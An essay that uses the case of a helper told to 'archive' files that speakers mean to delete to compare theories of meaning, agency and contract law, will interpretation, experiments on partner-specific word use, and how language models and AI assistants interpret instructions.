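A helper who learns that someone uses "archive" in an odd way still has to decide what to do. Suppose five people in one building tell him to archive some files, and all five expect him to delete them permanently.

Clara meant to say "delete", but she had just been talking about the company archive and said "archive" by mistake. Owen's records department has told him to have all closed cases archived. He thinks this means deleting them and passes the order on, but he only wants to do what the department asked. The user with the unwanted files has always said "archive" to mean "delete", and she wants her files gone. Mei knows the ordinary sense, but on the helper's first day she told him that when *she* says "archive", he should delete. Tom belongs to a team of four who have all used the word to mean "delete" for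 years.

If the helper knows all this, he should store Owen's files and delete everyone else's. Always following common usage would give the wrong result for four of the five, and always doing what the speaker expects would give the wrong result for Owen.

The table shows what "archive" means in each order according to three kinds of theory.

| | Common usage decides (Malcolm) | Deference decides (Jackman) | The speaker's intentions decide (Davidson) |
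| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clara: slip of the tongue | Storage | Storage | Deletion |
| Owen: misunderstanding | Storage | Storage | Storage, if he wants the helper to follow the department's usage |
| The user: private habit | Storage | Unclear | Deletion, if she expects the helper to understand |
| Mei: announcement | Deletion, if two people can have a common usage | Deletion | Deletion |
| Tom: small group | Deletion, if four people can | Deletion | Deletion |

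Some of these differences only concern how to describe a case. A follower of Malcolm can say that Clara's *word* meant storage although *she* meant deletion, and the helper will still delete her files. The disagreement about the user has practical consequences. Suppose that last month, after deleting a client's records, she signed a report stating that they "have been archived". The report was false if common usage decides what her word meant, but if her intentions decide, it was true, although it misled any reader who didn't know her habit.

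The case of Mei and Tom is difficult for anyone who relies on common usage, because doing so requires saying how many people must share a usage for it to count as common. On Miller's reading, Kripke may not face this difficulty.

### What counts as a linguistic mistake

The helper might try to correct people's mistakes and otherwise take them at their word. He would then need to know which of the five have made a mistake.

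Philosophers often count a use of words as correct if the speaker says something true. Reiland points out in *Linguistic Mistakes* that this standard doesn't apply to orders. "Read the paper!" is neither true nor false, and it doesn't become incorrect if nobody reads the paper. Yet people can surely misuse words when they give orders, so Reiland describes a second standard that applies to every kind of expression. Each expression has *use-conditions*, the circumstances it is for. "Ouch!" is for when you are in pain, and "I" is for talking about yourself. A speaker makes a linguistic mistake by using an expression with its meaning outside those conditions.

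In Reiland's simplest example, a traveler to Tallinn learns the Estonian words for hello and goodbye, "Tere!" and "Nägemist!", but mixes them up and greets the hosts with "Nägemist!" This is a mistake because the word is for parting, even though the traveler has said nothing false. Someone who can pronounce the Estonian sentence "Lumi on valge" but has no idea what it means can't make this kind of mistake with it, because they can't try to use it with its meaning.

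Slips of the tongue don't count as linguistic mistakes either. The philosopher Alan Millar thought that a speaker who says "oak" when they meant to say "beech" has misused "oak". Reiland replies that the speaker was trying to use "beech" and failed to produce it, and never tried to use "oak" with its meaning.

So Clara hasn't misused "archive". Owen has, and presumably the user has too, because both are trying to speak English and are wrong about one of its words. Mei and Tom haven't, since Reiland allows that a public language can be as small as "a local and temporary code established between two people". The user and her old helpers may also share such a code, if they have picked up her use of the word. Her order would then misuse the word only when she gives it to someone new.

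Some philosophers doubt that there are linguistic mistakes in this sense. Daniel Whiting suggests that a person who uses a word for red to talk about blue may be speaking a variant of English, or may have introduced an innovation. Reiland thinks this could be true of someone with no grasp of the word, but not of the traveler, who believes he is speaking Estonian and will change his usage when someone corrects him.

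Akeel Bilgrami has a more serious objection. He thinks the traveler has gone wrong only because he wants people to understand him, and so intends to speak as they do. According to Bilgrami, this intention has nothing to do with meaning, and without it "Nägemist!" would simply have meant hello when the traveler said it. Reiland replies that Bilgrami is assuming Davidson's picture, in which speakers give their words a meaning on each occasion. If Estonian words already have meanings, the traveler's intention instead makes the sounds a use of the Estonian word, and without it he wouldn't be speaking Estonian.

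Reiland admits that the notion of a linguistic mistake therefore depends on taking public languages seriously, so nobody can use it to refute Davidson, who doesn't do so. The notion is also not much help in deciding what to do with the files. Owen and the user have made the same linguistic mistake about the same word, but the helper should store Owen's files and delete the user's. Reiland can accept this, because if there are rules for using words, they have the same kind of force as the rules of etiquette or a game, and breaking one doesn't by itself give anybody a reason to do anything.

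### What the speaker would take back

If someone showed Owen the dictionary, he would give up his expectation about the files and say "then store them", because he wanted to do what the department meant. The user would change only her choice of word.

Clara would also give up only the word, but she already knows the right one and will probably use it next time. Mei would give up nothing, since she knew what was in the dictionary when she made her announcement. Tom might say that this is just how his team talks.

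Willingness to be corrected is therefore a good test if one asks exactly what the speaker would withdraw. Accepting some kind of correction is not enough, since Burge's orangutan drinker presumably would do that too.

Jackman suspects that Davidson sometimes confuses people who deliberately flout common usage with people who don't know it. Mei flouts it, so the helper should interpret her in her own terms. Owen and the user don't know it, so Jackman's default, that people intend to be understood in the ordinary way, would give both of them the ordinary meaning. But Jackman also considers which beliefs a speaker keeps after being corrected. Unlike the arthritis patient, the user learns what the word means and still believes she asked for something else. The default supports storage, but the belief she keeps supports deletion, so the table lists her case as "unclear".

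The test seems the better guide to what she wants, because the default is only a presumption about what people usually intend.

How rare a usage is matters much less. Rarity helps a listener guess what a stranger means, but it doesn't help him decide what to do once he knows. Owen and the user may be the only two people in the building who think "archive" means delete, so their usage is equally rare, but the helper should treat them differently. If a survey found that a third of office workers make the same mistake, a new helper would have a good reason to ask before storing anyone's files. But a helper who already knew what Owen and the user wanted would learn nothing about either of them from the survey.

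The test has limits, because a speaker might give up the plan to delete for reasons unrelated to the word. If the user's manager tells her that the law requires the company to keep the files, she may well tell the helper to store them. This doesn't show that she was asking for storage all along, because she has learned something about the files rather than about the word.

Jackman notes that people can opt out of common usage only with words for things they could identify without anyone's help. That may include "chair", but probably not "electron" or "elm". Mei can do it with "archive" because she knows how to tell whether a file is gone. Jackman adds that people tolerate private usage less where they have worked to keep a vocabulary precise, so they accept it more readily for "bug" than for "insect". A professional archivist might be less patient with Mei's usage than the helper is.

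### An agent who knows what the principal means

Lawyers have long dealt with the same problem, and the branch of law closest to the helper's situation is agency. An *agent* is a person who agrees to act on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. *Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) describes an agent as an extension of the principal, whereas a trustee is a substitute who has to act in someone else's best interests.

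DeMott was the reporter for the Restatement (Third) of Agency, published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. A Restatement sets out rules that American courts generally apply. Judges often follow it, though it isn't a statute.

Section 2.02 of this Restatement, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), covers how an agent should interpret what the principal says and does. An agent who knows that the principal attaches a particular meaning to a word should go by that meaning. Otherwise, the agent should interpret the instruction as a reasonable person in the agent's position would in context, including the circumstances the agent has notice of and the agent's duty of loyalty to the principal.

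Under this rule, the user's longtime helper has authority to delete her files because he knows that is what she means by "archive". A new helper should take the word in its ordinary sense unless he has notice of something that suggests otherwise, such as a warning from his predecessor. It doesn't matter how many other people use the word as she does.

Owen's order is harder to decide under the rule. If the helper knows that Owen takes "archive" to mean delete, that is a "meaning known by the agent", and the rule seems to support deleting the files. But section 2.02 defines the agent's authority partly by the principal's *objectives*, as the agent reasonably understands them, and Owen's objective is to do what the department asked. DeMott also writes that agents must interpret instructions as they reasonably understand the principal would wish at the time they decide how to act. A helper who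 knew about the misunderstanding would therefore have good grounds for storing the files, or at least for telling Owen before acting.

A reasonable reading can also differ from the most literal one. In an example from Open Casebook, Paul asks Adam to buy some first-edition gaming books for him. The seller, who bullied Paul in junior high school, has put a clause in the contract that requires Paul to arbitrate any claims about the bullying. Signing the contract is part of buying the books, but Adam has no authority to sign it, because nobody would reasonably read a request to buy books as permission to give up an unrelated right to a trial.

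### When two parties mean different things

The parties to a contract don't act for each other, so neither has a general duty to work out what the other wants. But American law still gives priority to what each knows about the other's meaning. The main rules are in the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, parts of which appear in Open Casebook's *Interpretation*.

Suppose the user pays a data company to "archive" her old drives every year. Section 201 distinguishes several possibilities:

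- If she and the company both mean deletion, the contract calls for deletion, whatever the dictionary definition is.
- If she means deletion and the company means storage, her meaning prevails if the company knew what she meant and she didn't know what it meant. The same rule protects the company in the reverse case.
- If neither knew, her meaning prevails if the company had reason to know it and she had no reason to know the company's. Again, the same rule also works the other way.
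- Otherwise, neither has to accept the other's meaning, and there may be no contract at all.

Common usage still matters, because a person usually has reason to know the ordinary meaning of a word. Section 202 also makes ordinary meaning the default. If a fire insurance policy covers lumber in "sheds", it doesn't cover lumber in the basement of a two-story warehouse unless something indicates that the parties meant it to. But under the official comment, this default applies when there is no contrary evidence and is "not a rule excluding contrary evidence". In another illustration, the parties to a sale of horsemeat scraps both know that their trade treats 49.5 percent protein as 50 percent, so a court should read "minimum 50%" to include 49.5 percent.

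*Joyner v. Adams* (1987), a North Carolina case in Open Casebook, shows why it matters what each side knew about the other's meaning. A developer leased land for an office park and had to pay extra rent if he hadn't developed all of it by a certain date. The owner thought this required him to have at least started constructing all the buildings. The developer thought he only had to divide the land into lots and prepare them for building, which is roughly what people in the local property market meant by "developed". The trial judge found that the two sides had meant different things and awarded the owner about $94,000 because the developer had drafted the clause. The appeals court sent the case back because the judge hadn't decided whether either side knew, or had reason to know, what the other meant.

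Merchants often have a history with each other that shows how they use a word. Section 1-303 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that American states have adopted, ranks the evidence. The express terms of the agreement come first, followed by *course of performance* (how the two parties have carried out this agreement so far), *course of dealing* (how they behaved in earlier transactions with each other), and *usage of trade* (what people in their business generally do). The Restatement gives the same ranking and credits it to two older sections of the Code, which section 1-303 has since replaced.

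A habit between two people therefore outranks a habit of the whole trade. If the data company has wiped the user's drives under several earlier contracts and she has never complained, that counts for more than what other data companies mean by "archive". Express terms rank above both kinds of habit, and "archive" is an express term, but the ranking doesn't settle what the word means. The parties' earlier dealings are evidence of that. According to the official comment, the Restatement's version of the ranking applies only to a choice among reasonable interpretations and doesn't override evidence of what the parties meant. The comment adds that contract law doesn't penalize people for departing from other people's usage, or from their own.

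Regular behavior doesn't always establish a meaning, however. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, several railroads agree to share the expenses of another railroad on a "wheelage basis". For years they pay in proportion to the stock they own. Then all but one agree that this was a mistake and that each should pay according to how much it uses the other railroad's property. The past payments don't support interpreting "wheelage" as stock ownership, because owning stock has so little to do with any possible meaning of the word.

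This reasoning doesn't clearly count against the user, even though deleting a file is also very different from archiving it. Most of the railroads called their past payments mistakes, but the user wouldn't say this about the files her old helpers deleted.

### "What is chicken?"

Judge Henry Friendly's opinion in *Frigaliment Importing Co. v. B.N.S. Int'l Sales Corp.* (1960) begins, "The issue is, what is chicken?" On May 2, 1957, a New York company had agreed to sell frozen chicken in two sizes to a Swiss company. The larger birds turned out to be stewing chickens, which are older and tougher than the young broiling and frying chickens the buyer had expected, and the buyer sued.

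The dictionaries gave both meanings, so Friendly looked for other evidence. The two sides' cables were mostly in German but used the English word "chicken". The buyer said it had chosen the word because the German "Huhn" covers stewing chickens as well as young ones. But the seller's representative testified that he had asked the buyer's contact in New York what kind of chickens it wanted, and that the contact replied "any kind of chickens" and confirmed that the cable meant "Huhn".

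The buyer also claimed that "chicken" meant young chicken in the poultry trade. One of its witnesses agreed, but in his own business he was careful to write "broiler" when he wanted a young bird. A witness for the seller said, "Chicken is everything except a goose, a duck, and a turkey." The seller was also new to the trade, and a trade's usage applies to an outsider only if the outsider actually knew of it or the usage is so widely known that a court can infer the outsider knew.

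Government regulations also supported the seller, since they listed stewing chicken as a class of chicken and the contract referred to government grading. So did the price, because the buyer had offered 33 cents a pound for the larger size when young birds of that weight cost between 35 and 37 cents. The seller would have lost money by supplying young birds.

Friendly ruled for the seller because the buyer had to prove that the contract used "chicken" in the narrower sense, which excludes stewing chickens, and had failed. He didn't decide that the word always includes stewing chickens.

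Neither company was using the word idiosyncratically, since dictionaries supported both meanings. But Friendly wrote that what the seller had in mind would not have mattered unless it coincided with an objective meaning of "chicken". A seller who privately called turkeys "chicken" would therefore have lost, though section 201 would give a different answer if the buyer had *known* about this habit when it signed. Friendly also quoted Oliver Wendell Holmes, who thought that a contract depends on the parties having said the same thing, not on their having meant the same thing. Holmes's view is hard to reconcile with the rule that a shared meaning prevails, which the American Law Institute published about two decades after Friendly's opinion.

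### "All for mother"

Unlike the parties to a contract, the people who inherit under a will usually haven't promised anything in return. Judges can therefore pay more attention to how the writer used words, although they can't ask the writer what the words meant.

Frederick Thorn left a will that read "All for mother" and disposed of about £8,000, according to the Pelorus Guardian and Miners' Advocate's *Shortest Will on Record* (1907). The court upheld the will and granted probate to his widow, Mary Ann. According to a summary of the case, *Thorn v Dickens* (1906), in *Administration of Trust [10th Post (Will)]* (2009), the court had heard evidence that Thorn habitually called his wife "mother" and concluded that he meant her.

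The same summary describes a much older case, *Parsons v Parsons*. A man left property to his brother Edward, but his only living brother was named Samuel. The court heard that the man habitually called Samuel "Edward" or "Ned", and Samuel inherited.

Plenty of husbands with children have called their wives "mother", while hardly anyone calls a man named Samuel "Edward". The courts accepted both habits, but they needed evidence of how the person who wrote the will used the word.

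The user's case resembles Thorn's. Showing Thorn a dictionary might have led him to write "wife" instead, but it would almost certainly not have persuaded him to leave his money to a different woman.

English law still restricts when judges can use evidence of what the writer of a will actually intended. Section 21 of the Administration of Justice Act 1982, which appears in the National Archives' *Peter Wilkinson v Jacqueline Ann Kirkham & Ors*, a 2026 High Court judgment, allows such evidence only if part of the will is meaningless or ambiguous on its face, or if other evidence shows that it is ambiguous in light of the surrounding circumstances.

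Suppose a friend of Thorn's had offered to testify that Thorn said he was leaving everything to his wife. Under the modern rule, the court could first hear evidence that he called her "mother", to show that the word might refer to either woman, and then hear the friend. If the words had been perfectly clear, the court could not have used the friend's testimony to interpret them, even if it was true.

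### Proof and other people's reliance

In all these areas of law, interpretation starts with common usage, but good evidence of what a particular person meant can displace that usage. This somewhat supports treating the user and the longtime helper the same way, because agents and merchants have worked under such rules for decades without needing to agree on a theory of meaning.

But the rules have purposes besides finding out what people mean, such as settling disputes about things a court can't observe. After a quarrel, either side can claim that it had always used a word in some convenient sense, so judges have reason to want other evidence. The buyer in *Frigaliment* may sincerely have meant young chickens. Judge Friendly thought it unnecessary to decide this, because the buyer hadn't proved that the contract used "chicken" in that sense. A helper who can ask the user what she wants doesn't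 need a rule about who has to prove what.

The trial judge in *Joyner* relied on a rule that courts should read an ambiguous clause against the party who drafted it. The appeals court explained that this rule rests on public policy and is hardly a way to find out what anybody meant. It usually protects people who had little power to change the wording.

The law also has to protect third parties, who may know nothing about a speaker's habits. Suppose the user writes to a storage company that her assistant "has authority to archive my old files". The assistant knows that she means deletion, so he has no *actual* authority to store the files, but he signs a five-year storage contract in her name. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent also has *apparent* authority if a third party reasonably believes that he has authority and the belief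 is traceable to something the principal said or did. The company read her letter in the ordinary way, so she will probably have to pay for the storage, though she can then complain to the assistant.

The law therefore reads "archive" in her own sense between her and the assistant, but in the ordinary sense between her and the company. The second reading doesn't show that she meant storage. The company may rely on the ordinary sense because it had no way of knowing about her habit, whereas the assistant did.

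## Experiments on how people and language models learn one partner's usage

In conversation, people can learn within minutes how a partner uses a word, whereas judges rely on witnesses and old correspondence to find this out. Psychologists have studied this kind of learning since the 1960s, usually by giving two people a set of pictures that have no names, so that they have to work out together how to talk about each one.

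### The ice skater

In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) seated eight pairs of Stanford students at tables, with an opaque screen between partners. Both partners had the same twelve cards, which showed abstract figures from the Chinese puzzle game tangram. One student, the *director*, had cards in a set order and had to get the other, the *matcher*, to put the matching cards in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked. The experimenters then rearranged both sets and the pair started again, for six rounds in all, which took about 25 minutes.

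In the first round, one director described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". By the fourth round, the director just called it "the ice skater". On average, directors used 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, and matchers put only 2 percent of the figures in the wrong place.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argue that the director and the matcher share responsibility for each reference. The director offers a description, and the two of them don't move on until the matcher has accepted it, by saying "okay" or simply by letting him continue. If she isn't sure which figure he means, she can repeat part of the description as a question, or say "uh" and wait for more. She needed to do this much less often once they had agreed on a description:

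| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Director describes the figure once and matcher accepts | 18% | 55% | 75% | 80% | 88% | 84% |
| Matcher asks for more description | 36% | 12% | 8% | 3% | 1% | 3% |

Within a round, directors said less partly because they had fewer figures left to tell apart, and the last card needed hardly any description. Descriptions shrank by 4.6 words from each position to the next in the first round but by only 0.4 words in the sixth, although the number of remaining figures fell just as fast. By then the pair had a name for each figure and used it wherever the figure came up.

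Krauss and Weinheimer had earlier found that speakers shortened their descriptions only if the listener could talk back. This counts against another possible explanation, that directors said less simply because they had got used to the figures. Changing the listener tests that explanation more directly.

### A new partner

Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating beliefs in conversation*, describe a pair who used 54 words to describe a figure in the first round, 11 in the third and 4 in the sixth. After six rounds, the experimenters replaced the matcher with someone who hadn't heard the earlier rounds. According to Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, directors then went back to long descriptions and worked out new short names with the new partner. The directors knew the figures as well as before, so they must have taken into account what the new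 matcher didn't know.

They were right to do so, because people who overhear such a conversation without having heard the start often can't understand the short names. But a name can spread if its users meet enough people. Hawkins and colleagues discuss a 2010 experiment by Fay, Garrod and others, in which groups of eight played a drawing game like Pictionary in pairs until everyone had played with everyone else. With the first few new partners, players started afresh, as the directors had. With later partners, their first drawings were closer to the simplified ones they had settled on before. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from only four groups.

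### Breaking an agreement

Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark found in 1996 that people may keep using an agreed name for an object even when a more general one would do. When a shoe was among other kinds of objects, speakers could pick it out by saying "the shoe". When the same shoe was among other shoes, they switched to a more specific name, such as "the pennyloafer". Many speakers went on saying "the pennyloafer" after the other shoes were gone. Brennan and Clark called such an agreement a *conceptual pact*, meaning that the partners temporarily agree to think of an object in a particular way.

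If a pact is an agreement between two people, a third person can't break it. Metzing and Brennan (2003), in *When conceptual pacts are broken*, tested whether listeners treat pacts this way. Each participant worked with a speaker who was secretly helping the experimenters, and the two settled on a name for an unusual object, such as "the shiny cylinder". Then either the same speaker or a different one asked for the object again, using the old name or a new one such as "the silver pipe".

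Participants found the object equally quickly when they heard the old phrase, whoever said it. When they heard the new phrase, they took about 286 milliseconds longer to look at the object if the original speaker said it than if a newcomer did, according to *Referential precedents in spoken language comprehension* (Kronmüller and Barr, 2015). A listener who has agreed on "the shiny cylinder" with someone expects that person to mean something else by "the silver pipe", but has no reason to expect this of a newcomer.

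Later experiments complicated this result. In 2007, Kronmüller and Barr played recorded voices to listeners and tracked their eye movements. A new phrase for a familiar object slowed listeners within 300 to 600 milliseconds, whoever was speaking. They began to take a new speaker into account only after about 1,500 milliseconds. In a simpler version of the task, this happened at about 900 milliseconds, but listeners who also had to remember a string of digits took more than 2,400 milliseconds.

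Brennan and Hanna (2009), in *Partner-specific adaptation in dialogue*, replied that adjusting to a partner does not have to happen late. They attributed the delay to the recordings, since nobody can reach an agreement with a recorded voice. They reanalyzed the data from Metzing and Brennan's live conversations and found that listeners took the new speaker into account at 600 to 900 milliseconds. Kronmüller and Barr pointed out that even in those data, the old phrase affected listeners during an earlier period regardless of who was talking.

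Kronmüller and Barr then combined the results of ten experiments. Listeners understood an old phrase faster when it came from the person who had introduced it. This advantage appeared almost at once, although Metzing and Brennan hadn't detected it. Listeners also took into account that a new phrase came from a newcomer, but only later. Much of the influence of an established phrase didn't depend on who was speaking.

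People keep track of who uses which words, but they also carry one person's usage over to others, at least briefly. In a 2010 experiment by Matthews and colleagues, for example, children between three and five often protested when an adult used a new name for a toy, even if that adult hadn't been there when they learned the old one. A helper who has spent years deleting files whenever one user says "archive" might make a similar mistake in a hurry, and delete the files of a colleague who uses the word in the ordinary way.

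Most of these experiments used objects without ordinary names, because agreements between partners have much larger effects when there is no ordinary name. "Archive" already has an ordinary meaning, so the closest comparison is a 2002 experiment by Barr and Keysar, in which a speaker always called a car "the sportscar" and a flower "the carnation". When listeners later heard "car", they tended to glance at the flower, because "carnation" starts with "car". They did this just as much with a new speaker as with the old one. This gives some reason to doubt that people track how each person uses common words as carefully as they do for tangrams.

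### Learning about one person and about everyone

Hawkins and colleagues wanted a single model that would explain both why people adapt to a partner and why they start afresh with a stranger. Their model treats understanding someone as a problem of statistical inference. A listener has expectations about how people in general use words, which serve as a starting point for each new partner. What the partner says and does then changes the listener's expectations about that partner and, to a smaller extent, about everyone else. The central formula is:

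P(φₖ, Θ | Dₖ) ∝ P(Dₖ | φₖ) × P(φₖ | Θ) × P(Θ)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- k is a particular partner.
- φₖ is a possible *lexicon* for that partner, which pairs each expression with what the partner uses it for.
- Θ is a possible description of the community, including which meanings are usual and how much people vary.
- Dₖ is the record of exchanges with the partner. In the picture tasks, it lists what the speaker wanted, what the speaker said and what the listener chose on each occasion.
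- P(Θ) is how probable the listener considered that description of the community beforehand.
- P(φₖ | Θ) is how probable it is that a member of such a community would have that lexicon.
- P(Dₖ | φₖ) is how probable the recorded exchanges would be if the partner had that lexicon.
- P(φₖ, Θ | Dₖ) is how probable the listener should consider the lexicon and the description of the community, taken together, after the exchanges.

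The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Multiplying the three terms on the right for every combination of φₖ and Θ, then scaling the results to add up to 1, gives the probability of each combination. Adding up each lexicon's probabilities across all the descriptions of the community shows what to expect from this partner. Adding up each description's probabilities across all the lexicons, using the records of every partner so far, shows what to expect from strangers.

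Suppose a director wonders whether a stranger would understand "the ice skater" as the name of a certain figure. She thinks either 80 percent of people would understand it or 20 percent would, and she gives the first possibility a probability of one in four. She therefore puts the chance that a stranger would understand at 35 percent (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2). If her first partner understands the name, she can rely on it with him, but her estimate for the next stranger rises only to 54 percent. It rises to 71 percent if a second partner also understands, and to 77 percent if a third does. Similarly, players in the drawing game started to trust their own shorthand only after several partners.

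The starting point can differ from word to word and from partner to partner. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a doctor who knows that nearly everyone shares her meaning of "dog", but that a new patient may not understand "sclerotic aorta" and a new colleague is more likely to. The model can also include levels between the individual and the community, so a listener could learn that four members of a team all use "archive" to mean "delete" without expecting other people in the building to do the same.

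The model also explains why descriptions get shorter. Speakers choose an expression by weighing how likely the listener is to understand it against the effort of saying it. At first, a speaker doesn't know which words will work, and a long description gives the listener several chances to identify the figure. Once the partner has responded correctly to a short name, the extra words take effort and add little.

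Its third main prediction is that the names people settle on depend on what they had to tell apart. A pair need a name like "pennyloafer" if they see the shoe among other shoes, but not if it is always the only shoe. Hawkins and colleagues compared simulations of all three patterns with existing data or new experiments, including a large online version of the partner-swapping task, and report that the model accounts for them. They built the model with these patterns in mind, so this is weaker evidence than if they had used it to discover them.

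All this learning depends on feedback. In the tasks that Hawkins and colleagues model, both people find out after each attempt which figure the speaker wanted and which one the listener chose. Someone who stores a user's files may get no feedback for months, and until then has no reason to revise the ordinary reading of the user's instructions.

Even immediate feedback can lead to repeated misunderstandings. Suppose a director says "the dancer" for one figure and the matcher picks another. The matcher learns which figure the director meant, and the director learns which figure the matcher took it to be. If each then adopts the other's usage, they will misunderstand each other again. Hawkins and colleagues deal with this partly by giving recent exchanges more weight than old ones, so that an early mix-up eventually stops affecting how the partners use the phrase.

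### New meanings or new uses?

Hawkins and colleagues quote Davidson on prior and passing theories and compare φₖ to an idiolect, which encourages the reading that he was right and that the pairs invented new meanings. But they reject his conclusion that languages, as philosophers have usually understood them, don't exist, because their model also requires expectations about the whole community.

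Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs described similar behavior without saying that any word had changed its meaning. They were explicitly interested in what a speaker refers to, not in what the speaker's phrase means. On their description, "the ice skater" can keep its ordinary English meaning while the director uses it to pick out a black paper shape that looks a little like a skater. A philosopher who thinks that common usage determines meaning could accept all the experiments' numerical results. Hawkins and colleagues note that it is hard to say what makes "upside-down martini glass" true of one drawing and not another, when neither is a martini glass.

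The formula doesn't solve Kripke's skeptical problem either. In a strange lexicon, "the ice skater" could pick out one figure for six rounds and a different figure from then on. This lexicon fits the first six rounds as well as the ordinary one does, so P(Dₖ | φₖ) is the same for both. The problem doesn't arise in the simulations because every lexicon in them pairs an expression with the same thing throughout. One could include the strange lexicon and give it a very low starting probability, but Kripke's skeptic would ask what fact about the speaker justifies that.

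The experiments also cannot show whether someone who had never met another speaker could mean anything, since all the participants had learned a language from other people. They are much better evidence about how to interpret someone. By the sixth round, directors used a fifth as many words as they had in the first, and the matchers still made few mistakes. Matchers would have lost most of the advantage of these shorter descriptions if they had interpreted every phrase the way a stranger would.

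### Kripke's challenge as a test for language models

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* uses the skeptic's argument to criticize how researchers test language models. A model that solves unfamiliar problems has still solved only finitely many, so its score can't establish that it has learned the general rule. The paper therefore proposes testing separately whether a model can state a rule and whether it can apply the rule to new cases.

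One test uses 214 pairs of school word problems. In an example from the paper, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model has to write a general formula for her income, (a − b − c) × d, and then use its own formula on a matching problem. In that problem, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53 of them, and sells the rest for $17 each, for an income of $3,485.

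Two versions of Qwen3, a family of open models, did about equally well when they could solve the second problem in any way they liked, but not when they had to use their own formulas:

| | Solves the problem directly | Uses its own formula | Uses its own formula, widest range of numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.6% | 86.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |

The larger model wrote the right formula for 191 of the 214 problems. It solved 181 of those with ordinary numbers but only 90 with numbers from the widest range, so wrong formulas weren't its main problem.

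In another test, the models received a rule for adding two numbers digit by digit and had to write down every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right when the numbers had five digits, and 39 percent right when they had 35 digits. It followed the rule correctly in only 24 of the 90 five-digit sums it got right.

The ten models tested included Llama 3.1, from 2024, and Qwen3, from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do at the end of 2026. The gap between right answers and right steps is of more lasting interest, because it shows that right answers alone are weak evidence that a model took the right steps.

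Probably no such test can answer Kripke's challenge, though. A person who tried to add 35-digit numbers in her head would probably fail, and Kripke's Smith would still say that she was adding and had made a mistake. A model that got every sum right would not persuade the skeptic either, because the test would have covered only finitely many sums. The paper's method measures how reliably a model applies a rule, which is useful to know whatever one thinks of the skeptic's argument.

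The paper also considers Kripke's own solution, but objects that people hold a speaker to a rule by continually correcting her, whereas a model taking a test is checked only against "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". This is a fair criticism of tests, but it applies less well to an assistant at work, because users can tell it when it has misunderstood them.

The right answers to the paper's problems don't depend on who is asking, so the tests can't show whether a model would learn that one user means "delete" by "archive". They could be adapted to do so. After a few exchanges with this user, the model would have to state what she means by the word and then apply that meaning to new cases, such as when she asks whether last month's files "have been archived" and they are only in storage. Then a second user, new to the model, would ask it to archive some files. The model could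 fail by storing the first user's files, because it hadn't learned enough from her, or by deleting the second user's files, because it had applied the first user's meaning to someone else. The test should count these errors separately, because reducing one could increase the other.

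## How an AI assistant should read a principal's instructions

A model could pass such a test and still mishandle the files, because it could know that a user probably means "delete" by "archive" without knowing how sure it should be before it destroys anything. Philosophers and computer scientists who apply theories of meaning to AI have mostly asked the more basic question of whether a machine can take an order as a person does.

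### Do machines read by form alone?

In his lectures on mathematics, Wittgenstein discussed the order "leave the room and don't leave the room". He thought it baffles people only because nobody has taught them a use for it. With the right training, they might take it as an order to stay in their seats and let their minds wander.

Philosophers who apply this part of Wittgenstein's work to AI conclude that the words of an order never fully determine how to carry it out. On their account, people mostly carry out orders in the same way because they share three nested layers of background. The outermost is culture, which a person shares with millions of others. Inside it are the person's social groups, and at the center is individual psychology, which is the hardest to match. For "archive", the layers would be how English speakers use the word, how the office uses it, and the habits of this one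 user.

These philosophers think machines lack all three layers. In their view, a machine processes symbols by fixed formal rules and can't reassess an order as a person would in a situation nobody foresaw. Programmers often respond by adding exceptions. If a machine told to pack as many oranges as possible squeezes them, the programmers forbid squeezing, then add another exception when the machine next does something unexpected. The alternative is to train machines on rules *in use*. A machine could observe people giving and carrying out orders in many situations, with information about who those people are. It could also carry out orders itself and learn only whether the result was satisfactory. A third possibility is to build different systems for different kinds of people.

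The premise that machines read commands by form alone fits a pocket calculator but is a poor description of the language models of 2026. Developers train these models on vast amounts of text in which people use words in context, and a model's response to a sentence depends on the conversation before it. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the company's 2025 guidelines for its models, describes OpenAI's strategy as following "do what I mean" and adds that language models are good at this. Their weaknesses don't fit the premise either. Qwen3-32B reached correct sums without following the prescribed steps, which a machine that can only execute a formal rule would be expected to follow.

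A defender can retreat to the weaker premise that a machine is sensitive to context only if further symbols encode that context. This is true of any computer program, but it no longer implies that machines will take orders literally. In practice, it means that while the user's old helpers remember what happened to her files, a new assistant knows only if someone has saved a record it can read.

Training an assistant on rules in use is still good advice, even if one rejects the premise, because that is how an assistant learns common usage. But it is a slow way to learn one person's usage. Under the proposal, trainers withhold their reasons because the machine could misread an explanation too. Kripke's skeptic would agree that it could, but in practice an assistant learns more from a user's plain definition than from several rounds of feedback without reasons.

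### Principles, repairs and responsibility

A developer might try to settle the matter by giving the assistant a principle, such as "do what the user intends" or "avoid causing harm". Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that somebody still has to decide what such a principle requires in a particular case. Even if the principle is clear and nobody reinterprets its words in a far-fetched way, it can leave open which facts matter and how much weight it has against another principle.

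Razeghi draws on work by Buyl and colleagues, who examined the judgments that developers use to train models. An annotator picks the better of two answers. Sometimes all the relevant principles favor the same answer, but in many cases they conflict or none of them decides the matter, so the annotator has to use discretion. The principles conflict in the order to archive the files, because being helpful to this user may require deleting them, while avoiding harm favors keeping them.

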